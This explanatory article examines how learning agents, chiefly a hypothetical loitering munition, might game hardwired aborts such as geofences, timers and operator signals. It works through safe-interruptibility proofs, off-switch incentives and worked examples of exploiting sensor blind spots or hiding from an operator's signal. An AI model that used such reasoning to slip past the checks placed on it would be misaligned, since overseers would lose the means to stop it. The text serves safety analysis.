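# Learned Agents Gaming the Triggers of Hardwired Aborts

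## What a hardwired abort is and what it means to game one

A hardwired abort is a device that can stop a machine and that the machine's own controller cannot switch off or rewrite. On a weapon or drone, it may be a timer that destroys the aircraft after a set number of minutes, a geofence that cuts the motors near the edge of a permitted area, or a tripwire that triggers an abort when a sensor reading crosses a limit. A timer or geofence is appealing because it is simple enough to check thoroughly, unlike most controllers produced by machine learning.

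A loitering munition is an expendable, uncrewed aircraft that circles over an area, detects a target, and flies into it and explodes. Its makers could train the controller in simulation by rewarding every hit, then fit all three devices and give the controller no access to them. A munition that blows itself up or drops from the sky at the fence hits nothing and earns no reward. Training might therefore favour flights that avoid setting off the triggers and reach the target before the timer runs out, so the devices may not solve the stopping problem even though the controller cannot resist them.

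This munition is a composite of features that exist in real weapons. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, found that people fix the loitering time, the area and the categories of target in advance. An operator who supervises the attack can call it off until a few seconds before impact, or order the weapon to destroy itself. Learned software is rarer. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, catalogued 24 loitering munitions and found references to AI in only two, the Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2.

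That has begun to change. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that in January 2026 a Swedish loitering munition ranked the objects it found on a test range and struck one by itself, within limits set by people and with a pilot in reserve. The Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that in July 2026 a group of drones with no antenna for reaching an operator flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, where one of them killed three people. No operator could have called those drones back, so only a device on board could have stopped them.

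### How an agent learns from reward

Those drones had learned to recognise targets, but the munition in the example has also learned to fly. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) describes its closest real counterpart, an interceptor drone trained in simulation and then flown against another drone in the Netherlands. Three of its six attempts on the real target ended in an interception, with the pilots taking over at the last moment to avoid a collision.

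Reinforcement learning trains an agent by letting it try actions and scoring the results. At each step, the agent observes part of the current state, which here is the positions, speeds and attitudes of both aircraft. It then picks an action and receives a numerical reward. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. In the interceptor, it is a neural network that takes in 114 numbers, including the target's estimated range and the aircraft's own airspeed, and outputs four, for the throttle and the control surfaces. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Training adjusts the policy over very many episodes towards higher returns.

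Van Hamersveld and colleagues rewarded their agent for closing on the target and for keeping it near the middle of the camera image. They penalised violent or nearly stalled flight, and added a bonus for interception that shrank with every step the agent took. An episode ended when the aircraft hit the target, climbed above 1,000 metres, left a set area or ran out of time. These limits were rules of the simulator, though they resemble a geofence and a timer. In real flight, they relied on a pilot who could switch the controller off.

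Most algorithms count later rewards for less than earlier ones. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and the factor fixes how far ahead an abort can matter. Van Hamersveld and colleagues raised theirs from 0.99 to 0.999. At fifty steps a second, a hit ten seconds away counts for less than 1 percent of its value at 0.99 and for about 61 percent at 0.999. Losing that hit to a self-destruct would barely register in training at the lower figure.

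Researchers usually write such a task as a Markov decision process. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, give the standard form: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a distribution from which the starting state comes. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A hardwired abort belongs to the transition rule. Under some condition the process jumps to a state from which no further reward comes, and in the mathematics this is one more fact about the environment, like the wind or the ground. (For a timer, the state has to include the time left.)

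Algorithms differ in how they estimate what follows an action. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves that estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best known action in the next state. It uses that best action even if a different one was taken, perhaps because a person took over the controls. Q-learning is therefore off-policy, meaning that the policy it evaluates need not be the one that produced the data.

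Sarsa is on-policy. It moves its estimate towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next, so interruptions that reduce reward also lower the estimated value of the actions leading up to them. Policy-gradient methods are also on-policy. They run the current policy, record the returns, and adjust the policy's parameters directly so that actions with high returns become more likely. The interceptor uses one of these methods, proximal policy optimisation. Whether a learner is on-policy matters for safe interruptibility. A learner is safely interruptible if it comes to act as if it would never be interrupted again.

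### Disabling the abort and avoiding its trigger

Leike and colleagues argue that if shutdown means a return of zero, an agent that could otherwise expect a positive return does better by preventing the shutdown. An agent that expects a negative return does better by causing it. If a hit is worth 10 and the munition, left alone, hits four times in five, its expected return is 8. An abort that ends a quarter of all flights before the hit, regardless of how the flight was going, lowers the expected return to 6. The difference of 2 is the off-switch incentive, the extra reward the agent could expect if nothing could stop it. The agent can have this incentive without any wish to survive, because shutdown ends its chance to earn more reward.

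An agent can recover the 2 points by disabling the mechanism or by acting so that its trigger does not fire. Leike and colleagues built a small grid world where the agent can do the first: a tile in a corridor stops it half the time, and it can turn the interruption off by taking a longer path to press a button. An agent cannot disable a hardwired abort, but it still gains by avoiding the trigger. A flight path that halves the chance of an abort, from a quarter to an eighth, is worth 1 point more.

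Some devices that look hardwired are not. *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, by Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues, reports that geofences on commercial drones typically run as software alongside the autopilot, on the same processor and with the same sensors, so an autopilot failure also disables the geofence. The paper's alternative, a NASA prototype called Safeguard, is a separate box with its own satellite, inertial and altitude sensors, and its signal can cut power to the motors. NASA (2020) flew drones with Safeguard on board and deliberately terminated two of them. A controller has no electronic route into such a box, but the box acts on measurements of the aircraft's position and motion, and the controller's actions change both.

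Whether an agent acts on the incentive depends on its training. Gaudet (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets*, trained flight controllers for a simulated missile interceptor and fixed the network's weights after training. Such a controller learns nothing lasting from an abort in service, so its behaviour depends on whether the simulated flights included the abort and how the score treated it. In Gaudet's set-up, breaking the structural load limit ended the episode, stopped further reward and incurred a 10-point penalty, equal in size to the reward for a near hit.

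Losing future reward does not always teach an agent to avoid an abort. Van Hamersveld and colleagues at first just ended the episode when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air passed 25 degrees, which they took as a conservative limit for avoiding a stall. Many episodes ended that way and the agent did not learn to avoid it, so they added a penalty for time steps above a threshold angle. This is one difficulty in one project, and a stall differs from a fence, but it is a reason not to predict an agent's behaviour from reward calculations alone.

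The policy also needs some input that shows how close the trigger is. The interceptor's inputs don't include its position on a map, its altitude, or the time since launch. A policy with only these inputs could still learn general habits that happen to suit a fence or a clock. For instance, every policy that van Hamersveld and colleagues trained went to full throttle at once, which would help against any deadline. But such a policy could not turn back at the fence or hurry more as the deadline approached.

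### When avoidance becomes gaming

Avoiding a trigger is often what the designer intended. Safeguard, for example, sets three boundaries around a drone's permitted area. The drone must never cross the hard boundary. The terminate boundary, where the system cuts power to the motors, lies inside the hard boundary by the greatest distance the drone could still travel without power. A warning boundary lies further in. Because that distance changes with the drone's motion, a slow drone can fly closer to the hard boundary than a fast one before the cut-off fires. A policy that slows down near the boundary is complying with the design, since it makes both a cut-off and an escape less likely.

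The position reading can also be wrong. Dill and colleagues list common causes in satellite navigation, such as signals that are reflected or blocked by buildings. If the training simulation contains a spot where the reading is 30 metres too far inside the fence, the best-scoring route to a target may run through that spot and over the real limit without triggering the cut-off. That would be gaming the trigger, because the route makes the cut-off less likely to fire without reducing the danger. Dill and colleagues recommend independent sensors with malfunctions in mind, not a controller that exploits them, but the sensors would help against both because an error in the autopilot's reading would no longer be an error in the fence's.

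An agent games a hardwired abort when it lowers the chance that the abort fires without also lowering the danger. Leike and colleagues draw a more general version of this distinction. They score each agent with a reward function R, which the agent receives, and a performance function R*, which it never sees and which captures what the designers want, including safety. Gaming raises R without raising R*. Compliance and gaming both keep the abort from firing, so they look the same in a log of the trigger. A low count of aborts is therefore weak evidence of safety unless someone has measured the danger by other means.

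### Which triggers an agent can influence

A trigger is behaviour-contingent if its chance of firing depends on what the agent does, and exogenous otherwise. Geofences and tripwires are behaviour-contingent. So are the boundary and threshold rules of a NASA flight-termination system for rockets, which covered measured quantities, the vehicle's present position and the point where it would come down. *Autonomous Flight Safety System September 27, 2005, Aircraft Test* (Simpson, 2005) describes a test of the system aboard a light aircraft.

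| Trigger | Type | Compliance | Gaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geofence | Behaviour-contingent | Staying well inside the limit | Crossing the limit where the position reading is wrong |
| Sensor tripwire | Behaviour-contingent | Keeping the measured quantity within bounds | Keeping the reading within bounds while the quantity is not |
| Self-destruct timer | Exogenous | Finishing early with the same care | Finishing early by taking less care over the target |
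| Operator signal | Either | Giving the operator no cause to stop the flight | Hiding the cause, or flying where the signal does not arrive |

The timer is a difficult case. The munition can't slow the clock, so strictly speaking there is no trigger to game. But it can strike before the time runs out, which leaves the abort nothing to prevent. Whether this is good depends on what the timer is for. An early strike serves the timer's purpose if that purpose is to limit how long a live weapon stays over an area, but not if the munition saved the time by doing less to tell a tank from a bus.

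Some timers are also less independent of the agent than they look. Van Hamersveld and colleagues ended a training episode once the camera had gone four seconds without detecting the target, and every detection reset the count. In one real flight, the detector locked on to a bird or another aircraft. A false detection like that would have kept such a timer from firing even with no target in view.

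An operator may signal an abort because of how the vehicle is flying or for an unrelated reason. Bode and Watts describe an operator's power to wave off a strike if battlefield conditions change, which may have nothing to do with how the munition flies. The interceptor's pilots, by contrast, broke off two runs at a simulated moving target because the aircraft was steering away from it.

Aborts also differ in what happens after the trigger fires. An override replaces the agent's actions for a while and then lets the task go on, as when an operator sends a munition back to loitering. A termination ends all further reward, as self-destruction does. In training, the programmer can also truncate a run, ending it early but crediting the agent with the reward it could have expected afterwards. A truncated run and a terminated one may look identical on screen, but the agent learns only from the terminated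 run that being stopped loses reward.

### Three answers to test

On the optimistic view, a hardwired abort removes the problem because the agent has no switch to reach, so it pursues its mission and any way it learns to avoid the abort is compliance. If this is right, danger should be low when triggers rarely fire, and agents should be no more reckless with a timer than without one.

On the pessimistic view, the abort only moves the problem. The reward that once favoured disabling the switch now favours exploiting blind spots in the sensors and rushing to finish before the abort fires. A more capable agent will find more of these ways around the abort, and the triggers would then stop firing even though the danger was no lower.

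Whether an agent learns to game an abort may also depend on whether it was trained on-policy or off-policy, whether the simulation included the abort, whether a stopped run was scored as a loss or as if it had continued, and whether the agent's inputs revealed the trigger. If so, one controller could learn to game the same fence and timer that cause no problems with a controller trained differently.

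## What the proofs of safe interruptibility cover

Theorems cover only one of the conditions that might determine whether an agent learns to game an abort, namely the learning algorithm. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked how people can keep interrupting a machine while it learns without teaching it to prevent or seek the interruptions.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" opens with the example of a warehouse robot that earns more for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in. If the robot treats these shutdowns as part of the job, they unintentionally give it more reason to stay indoors.

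### The interruption scheme

Orseau and Armstrong begin by treating an interruption as a change in the agent's behaviour, not in the world around it. During an interruption, a second policy picks the actions, and the learner keeps receiving ordinary observations and rewards as if it had chosen those actions itself.

An interruption scheme has three parts. The initiation function I takes the history so far and returns a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means the situation definitely requires an interruption. The interruption policy, πINT, then picks the actions, such as stepping back or stopping all movement. The third part, θ, is a number between 0 and 1 that caps the probability that an interruption triggered by I takes place. The trigger doesn't have to involve a person. In one of the paper's examples, a detector recognises that a robot is at the edge of a cliff, so either a geofence or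 a red button can serve as I.

Together these turn any base policy π into an interruptible policy, which is a mixture of two policies:

INT(π)(a | h) = θ·I(h)·πINT(a | h) + (1 − θ·I(h))·π(a | h)

Here h is the history and a is the action. At the cliff edge, with I = 1 and θ = 0.9, the interruption makes the robot step back with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot takes the action its own policy picks. θ must stay below 1 for a while because an interruption that never failed could keep the agent from learning where its own choice leads. It must also rise towards 1, or the abort would be permanently unreliable.

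The definition of safe interruptibility compares two futures. Take the history that the interrupted agent has produced up to some moment, and suppose that no interruption ever happens again. In one future the agent follows its base policy from there, and in the other it follows the best possible policy. The base policy is safely interruptible if the difference in value between the two shrinks to zero as learning goes on. This must hold for every initiation function and every interruption policy, with some sequence of θ that tends to 1. (In the strong version the difference itself vanishes, and in the weak version only its average over time does.)

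*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "interruptibility" in another sense, for agents that operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse, and that cannot tamper with the mechanisms for doing so. It advises developers to build these mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop. A hardwired abort follows that advice but can still fail Orseau and Armstrong's test, which concerns what the agent learns.

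Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility does not mention danger. A safely interruptible munition flies as though the fence did not exist. It has no reason to seek out a spot where the position reading is wrong, but it also has no reason to slow down near the boundary. If the best-scoring target lies beyond the fence, the munition heads straight for it, and only the abort can stop it. Orseau and Armstrong can accept this because they assume the designer wrote a correct reward function for the task. A reward for hits alone does not meet that assumption because it leaves out the harm the fence is meant to prevent.

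### Why an agent settles for 1.8

An agent that does as well as it can, taking interruptions into account, is not always safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong prove this using an example with two states and a discount factor of 0.5.

In state 1, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent where it is, while action a gives a reward of 1 and moves it to state 2. In state 2, action a again gives a reward of 1, but with probability θ an interruption forces the agent to take action b, which gives no reward.

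Without interruptions the agent should always choose a, which is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Staying in state 1 for ever is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. With interruptions, the value of choosing a is less than

1 + 0.5(1 − θ) + 0.25/(1 − 0.5)

which comes to 1.75 when θ is 0.5. This is an upper bound, because it counts only the first possible interruption and treats every later step as if it paid the full 1. By the same formula, staying put is already the better choice at θ = 0.4, and as θ approaches 1 the bound falls to 1.5. So the agent takes its 0.9 a step and never enters state 2, and no interruption ever reaches it. Measured against the best policy in a world without interruptions, it loses 0.2 at every step, and more learning doesn't close the gap.

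This agent understands its situation correctly and collects as much reward as the situation allows. Whether its choice counts as compliance or gaming depends on what the two states stand for, though the mathematics is the same in both cases. If state 2 is the ground beyond the fence, the agent is doing what the fence's designer wanted, but if state 2 is open airspace and state 1 is a valley that the operator's signal does not reach, the agent is hiding from the operator.

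### One term in the update rule

Training produces either the agent that goes for 2 or the one that settles for 1.8, depending on which next action the update rule uses.

Q-learning's term, γ max Q(s′, a′), uses the estimate for the best action in the next state, whichever action the agent takes there. If the agent moves from state 1 to state 2 and an interruption then forces action b, the update for the move still uses the estimate for action a, so the move's estimate settles at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The estimate for staying in state 1 settles at 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so the agent goes on preferring the move, however often an interruption follows it. The interruptions do give the agent experience of action b in state 2, and the low estimate that action gets is accurate.

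Sarsa's term, γQ(s′, a′), uses the value of the action actually taken, which is the forced one at least half the time. Its estimate for the move therefore falls below 1.75, compared with 1.8 for staying, so Sarsa becomes the agent in the counterexample.

Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a small change to Sarsa, which they call Safe-Sarsa. The update samples the next action a′ from the agent's own policy instead of using the action the interruption forced. The estimates then converge to the same values whatever θ is.

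Q-learning's immunity also depends on crediting each outcome to the action the machine carried out. A controller with no electronic link to the abort may have access only to the action it proposed. If the machine did b but the log records a, the interruption lowers the estimate for a, and taking the maximum no longer prevents this. (Theorists model this setting as a modified-action decision process.) Some researchers log the proposed action deliberately. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier off-policy method that hands control to a recovery controller near danger and relabels those steps with the action the task policy had proposed. An engineer who picks Q-learning for its safe interruptibility would have to check which action is logged.

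### Policy gradients

The interceptor drone described earlier learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method, not by Q-learning or Sarsa. Orseau and Armstrong said it was unclear whether methods that search directly for a policy could easily be made safely interruptible. Leike and colleagues wrote that policy gradients, like Sarsa, are not safely interruptible as they stand, but that a simple modification sometimes helps.

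Daneshmand and colleagues have since worked out a correction for PPO. They trained simulated walking robots, with a recovery controller that takes over whenever the robot leaves a safe region. Ordinary PPO treats the recovery controller's actions as the policy's own, which biases every update. The corrected gradient is the average over runs of

(sum of ∇ log π(a | s) over the steps where the policy was in control) × (return of the whole run)

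The sum omits the steps under the recovery controller, but the return still includes the reward from those steps. The estimate is unbiased for the return that the policy and the recovery controller earn together, which is also what the agent in the two-state example maximises. A policy trained this way learns to avoid takeovers that reduce its reward, and to accept or even seek those that don't.

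That suits the purpose of *SafeExplorer*, since the recovery controller stays on after training and the aim is fewer falls. The method cut training falls by a factor of 21 to about 255 on three simulated robots, compared with ordinary PPO. But it is not safe interruptibility, and "unbiased" here means the opposite of "unaffected by interruptions". Daneshmand and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between returns with and without takeovers, and the bound shrinks as the safe region grows. The distortion should therefore matter least for an abort that rarely has cause to fire.

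*Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) notes that when the overridden steps are left out, a policy gets no learning signal from them, so it can stay unreliable in the states that often trigger an intervention. If a munition is trained behind a fence that always works, nobody therefore knows much about what its controller would do if the fence failed.

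### The assumptions applied to a munition

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa rest on conditions that only some aborts meet. One is that an interruption overrides the agent's action but lets the task continue, as when a geofence turns an aircraft around. Self-destruction fails this condition because it ends the task. The learner then counts future reward as zero, which lowers its estimate of the value of the munition's last action before the abort. Even Q-learning can therefore learn to avoid the abort.

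The proofs also require that the agent can get from any state to any other in finite time. A crashed aircraft cannot return to its launch point. A simulator can supply a new aircraft for the next episode, which makes the launch point reachable again in the learner's records, but this does not recover the reward lost in the aborted flight.

Another theorem by Orseau and Armstrong does not need this requirement. It concerns an idealised agent, too demanding for any computer to run, that learns to act well in every deterministic computable environment, including those where some mistakes are permanent. They show that a modified version of this agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense. The result counters the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being stopped. It gives little assurance about self-destruction, though, because the definition compares the agent with the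 best policy from the same moment onwards. Once the munition has blown up, the best policy earns nothing either, so the munition meets the definition.

The proofs also require finitely many states and actions, with every action tried infinitely often in every state. The two-state example can easily meet these conditions. The interceptor's inputs vary continuously, so its policy will almost never receive exactly the same input twice. Training in simulation can cover many situations, but the guarantee holds only in the limit and doesn't specify how many flights are enough.

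The proofs also require θ, the probability that the abort works, to stay below 1 as it rises. Orseau and Armstrong prove that one sufficient schedule is θ = 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of visits to the state and c is a constant no larger than 1. With c = 1, the abort works nine times in ten after 100 visits and 99 times in 100 after 10,000. A smaller c makes the abort dependable sooner, but the agent then learns more slowly about what happens past the point of interruption. The condition is easy to meet in a simulator, where a failed abort does no harm. On a test range, engineers would have to set a flight-termination system to fail now and then, and it is hard to imagine any range accepting that. A hardwired abort in service is meant to work every time, with θ equal to 1.

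Another reason the proofs don't cover a self-destruct timer is that Orseau and Armstrong leave to future work scheduled interruptions, such as a stop every night at 2 a.m. or one the agent is told about in advance. In those cases, they want the agent to prepare so that the stop disrupts its current tasks as little as possible, and they suspect this may need a completely different solution. A munition with a deadline could easily prepare by hurrying its attack.

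### Policies frozen before launch

Orseau and Armstrong also note in passing that an engineer can train an agent to completion with any standard algorithm, including Sarsa, and only then add the interruptions. This point may matter more for weapons than the theorems do. The resulting agent is safely interruptible because it stopped learning before the first interruption. They consider the problem serious only for agents that keep learning while people interrupt them.

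For many weapons, engineers could leave the abort out of the simulator, train the controller, freeze it, and then add the timer and the fence. No training flight would end at the fence or run out of time, so training would give the controller no reason to avoid the fence or rush to beat the timer. This is the best theoretical support for the optimistic view, and it applies whether the abort overrides the controller or destroys the weapon.

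Freezing a policy protects against this gaming only if the abort was also missing from training. Gaudet's interceptor and that of van Hamersveld and colleagues both trained in simulators that ended the flight at certain limits, and freezing such a policy preserves whatever it has learned about those limits. Designers also have a good reason to include the abort in training, because a controller trained without it will trigger it in flight and lose aircraft.

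By contrast, if a controller plans during flight and its model of the world includes the fence, then even before it has experienced an abort it can work out that crossing would reduce its reward. It is then in the same position as the agent that settles for 1.8, even if its software never changes.

An override can also affect a policy's later behaviour within a flight, even when its weights are frozen. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, trained a simulated drone whose network carries a memory from one step to the next. Another controller then took over for a second or two in mid-flight, while the memory kept updating based on manoeuvres the policy had not chosen. They ran each flight twice from the same starting conditions, with and without the takeover. In about 15 percent of these pairs,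 the interrupted drone collided after regaining control and the uninterrupted one did not. The rate fell to between 4 and 6 percent for networks that also received a signal marking the overridden steps.

That is a loss of skill, not avoidance. In training, the overrides began at random moments, so the policy could do nothing to prevent them. But the remedy gives the policy an input that shows when an override has happened. If overrides depended on the policy's behaviour, it could use that input during training to learn what triggers them.

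The bigger difficulty is that people update weapons whose algorithms were frozen. The January 2023 version of the US directive on autonomy in weapons, annotated in Scharre's *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), requires tests to confirm that the algorithms can be rapidly reprogrammed on new data. Later changes must be tested again to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features. This wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. There is also military pressure to make updates quickly. In a workshop scenario described in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, an enemy puts tyres on its tanks, the sensors no longer recognise the tanks, and the targeting software needs an update.

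An update that only teaches the software about tyres raises no problem with aborts, but retraining the flight policy on records of real sorties can, because some of those sorties will have ended in an abort. The fleet is then learning under interruption, one software version at a time, even though no single munition learns in the air, so it again matters whether the algorithm is on-policy.

Discarding aborted sorties before retraining introduces a bias of its own, as *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* shows with a small example. In a version of that example with a munition, one route leads to a hit half the time and otherwise strays over the fence, where there is nothing to hit. Another route leads to a hit four times in five and never comes near the fence. Deleting every aborted flight makes the first route appear to succeed every time, so the retrained policy prefers it and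 triggers the abort more often than before. This is the opposite of gaming, but the abort has still distorted the policy, and the policy wastes munitions.

### Several agents learning together

Everything so far concerns a single learner. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) shows that a group of safely interruptible agents is not always safely interruptible as a group.

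"Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" illustrates the problem with a thought experiment about two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam sits in the front car and often takes over to brake, while Bob, in the car behind, never does. Both cars earn reward for arriving quickly and lose a little for driving too close to the car ahead. Braking slows both cars down, and Adam does not dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him, so Bob's car does best by following too closely and accepting the small penalty. Adam's brake still works, but he is now afraid to use it even when there is snow on the road, which makes the road more dangerous. This is a clear case of gaming a trigger, because Bob's car makes the interruption less likely, even though Adam only interrupts his own car.

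Each agent's environment includes the other agents, and interrupting them changes their behaviour. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore drop the comparison with a best policy, which has no fixed meaning when the agents are all adapting to one another. They instead require that exploration never ends and that each agent's updates to its estimates, given the current estimates, the state and the action, do not depend on θ.

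Q-learners meet this requirement if they can see every agent's actions, but not if they see only their own. A matching game shows why. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if they choose the same number. Interruptions force the first agent to play 0 and the second to play 1. Suppose the second agent currently prefers 1 and picks at random with probability ε. When the first agent plays 0, it earns the reward with probability ε(1 − θ)/2. With ε at 0.2, that is 10 percent without interruptions and 1 percent when θ is 0.9. The first agent cannot tell that the change comes from interruptions to its partner, so it learns that 0 is a bad choice.

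El Mhamdi and colleagues fix this by signalling all the agents whenever any of them is interrupted, so that they all ignore that step. Dropping single steps is safe here, unlike dropping whole flights, because in their model whether an interruption happens depends on the state and actions at the start of the step, not on how the step turns out. Each outcome therefore still appears in the right proportion in the remaining steps. A simulator can easily send this signal to a group of munitions in training, but munitions that learned from real sorties would need records of when every other member of the group was overridden.

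The proofs in both papers, apart from the one about the idealised agent, apply to learners that store a separate value for each state and action. El Mhamdi and colleagues name neural networks as the natural next case and warn that a network may overfit to the states that interruptions push the agents into.

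## Why an abort that ends the mission is different

Self-destruction really does end all reward, so a learner that records zero for everything after it is correct. The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa do not cover this case.

### Zero after the abort

Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, write out the Q-learning target for a task in which some steps end the run:

r + γ(1 − c) max Q(s′, a′)

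Here c is 1 if the step ended the run and 0 otherwise. When c is 1, the maximum over next actions, which made Q-learning immune to overrides, drops out of the target, leaving only the last reward r.

Suppose crossing a fence leads to self-destruction three times in ten, and otherwise to a state worth 0.90. Without discounting, repeated updates pull the estimate for crossing towards 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.63. The estimate for the preceding step also moves towards 0.63, and so on back to the launch point, where the agent compares this route with others. On-policy and off-policy learners both arrive at this figure.

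Honda and colleagues studied a case where it is wrong to count the reward after a failure as zero. They trained a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast around a track. After each crash, a second controller backed it away from the wall, and the car was driving again within seconds. Treating the crash as the end of the run leaves out all the reward the car gets afterwards, which they call a "hidden collision penalty" because nobody wrote it into the reward. On one simulated track, the true return fell by about a third just before a crash, but the return cut off at the crash fell almost to zero. They corrected the training target by adding the value of the car's state after recovery, discounted for the time lost. A munition that has exploded has no such state, so the full penalty is correct in that case.

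The larger penalty did not make the car drive more carefully. On that track, the controller trained with it crashed in 70 percent of test runs, compared with 3 percent for the corrected controller, which also used a second change to stabilise learning. The neural network had smoothed over the sudden drop in value near the wall. A munition's network could blur the edge of a fence in the same way, causing more aborts than a perfect calculation would. Honda and colleagues also tried treating recovery as instantaneous, so that the only consequence of a crash was the penalty written into the reward, and that car crashed in every run. Compensating an agent for being stopped carries a similar risk, since it can also remove the agent's reason to avoid the danger.

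The agent can learn where the abort fires without being given a description of it. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, modelled an outside observer who adds up hidden costs as the agent acts and becomes more likely to end the run as the total grows. The agent sees only whether the run has ended. The researchers proved that it can still estimate the cost of each action in each state, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n visits. It also learns from steps on which the run continues. The method is meant for helpful uses, such as letting a self-driving car learn what makes passengers uncomfortable enough to take over. The result also means that keeping a fence's coordinates secret from the controller gives little protection if the training flights include the fence.

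An abort that ends the mission leaves the agent with zero further reward. That deters only an agent that expects something better, and when every reward is negative it draws the agent towards failure, as *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) points out. Something like this may have happened in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), where a simulated robot arm moves among pillars and loses reward at most steps. When collisions ended the run, the arm without an extra safety term in its reward came to collide every time. The paper treats this as a failure to learn, but an agent that collided to avoid further penalties would behave the same way. A munition penalised for every second of flight could similarly learn to seek out the fence that triggers its abort.

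### Three routes to one target

In this invented example, a munition earns a reward of 1 for a hit and nothing otherwise, and an abort destroys it if its position reading crosses a fence. A route's value is s(1 − p), where s is the chance of a hit without the abort and p is the chance that the abort fires first.

| Route | s | p | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct, across forbidden ground | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
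| Interior, inside the fence throughout | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Blind spot, across forbidden ground where the sensor reads badly | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.862 |

Without the blind spot, the abort would work as intended. The agent would give up the direct route and fly the interior one, losing 0.10 compared with having no abort. Instead, it uses the blind spot to fly over forbidden ground and is as dangerous to the people below as it would have been on the direct route.

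The abort has penalised detection but not the danger itself. Even if every abort comes in time to prevent harm, 98 of every 100 flights complete the dangerous crossing, compared with 70 on the direct route. An engineer reading the log might conclude that the controller had become fifteen times safer, because the log would show 2 aborts per 100 flights where the direct route would have produced 30.

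If the agent could reach the wiring, disabling the abort would still be worth 0.90 − 0.862, or about 0.038. It would have been worth 0.10 before the agent found the blind spot, so without touching the device the agent has recovered more than 60 percent of the value it had lost to the abort. Any other action that lowers p works the same way. On the direct route, the abort reduces the value by 0.27, and each percentage point off p restores 0.009. If a change in height or speed cut p there from 0.30 to 0.10, the direct route would be worth 0.81, more than the interior route.

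Only differences in p matter to the choice. An abort that fires on a fifth of flights whatever the route multiplies all three values by 0.8, and the agent flies the direct route as if there were no abort. (If the chance builds up with time in the air, shorter routes gain, which is the problem with timers.)

### How good the sensor has to be

The agent prefers the interior route once 0.88(1 − p) falls below 0.80, which happens when p exceeds 1 − 0.80/0.88, or about 0.091. The sensor therefore has to catch only slightly more than one blind-spot flight in eleven. This low threshold counts in favour of hardwired aborts, since a device with many gaps can still change what the agent does.

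A fence works best when the agent has little to gain by crossing it. The required detection rate is low here because the interior route is nearly as good as the others. If that route succeeded only half the time, the sensor would have to catch 43 percent of blind-spot flights. If the agent could reach the target only by crossing forbidden ground, staying inside would be worth nothing, and crossing would be better whenever p was below 1.

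False alarms also increase the detection rate the sensor needs. Suppose the engineers make the trigger more sensitive and it destroys 5 percent of munitions that stay inside the fence. The interior route falls to 0.76, and the sensor must catch 13.6 percent of blind-spot flights instead of 9.1 percent. Greater sensitivity helps only if it raises detection in the blind spot by more than those 4.5 percentage points.

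The agent must also discover that using the blind spot gives better results on average. The gap between 0.862 and 0.80 is small compared with the random variation between flights, so telling the two routes apart with reasonable confidence takes nearly 300 flights along each. That many flights are easy to run in a simulator but hard to run on a test range. So for a controller trained in simulation, much depends on whether the simulated sensor has the same blind spots as the real one.

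### The off-switch game

Everything so far assumes an agent that gains nothing from being stopped. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which an agent would have an incentive to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot considers one action, worth U to a human. The robot can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Acting at once includes disabling the switch or otherwise keeping the human from using it, so using a blind spot to avoid being stopped would count too.

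The robot is trying to maximise U but does not know what U is. The human does know, and if she is rational she allows the action only when U is positive. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)], where E is the average over the robot's uncertainty. Without her, the best the robot can do is act or switch off, whichever looks better on average. The value of deferring is the difference:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

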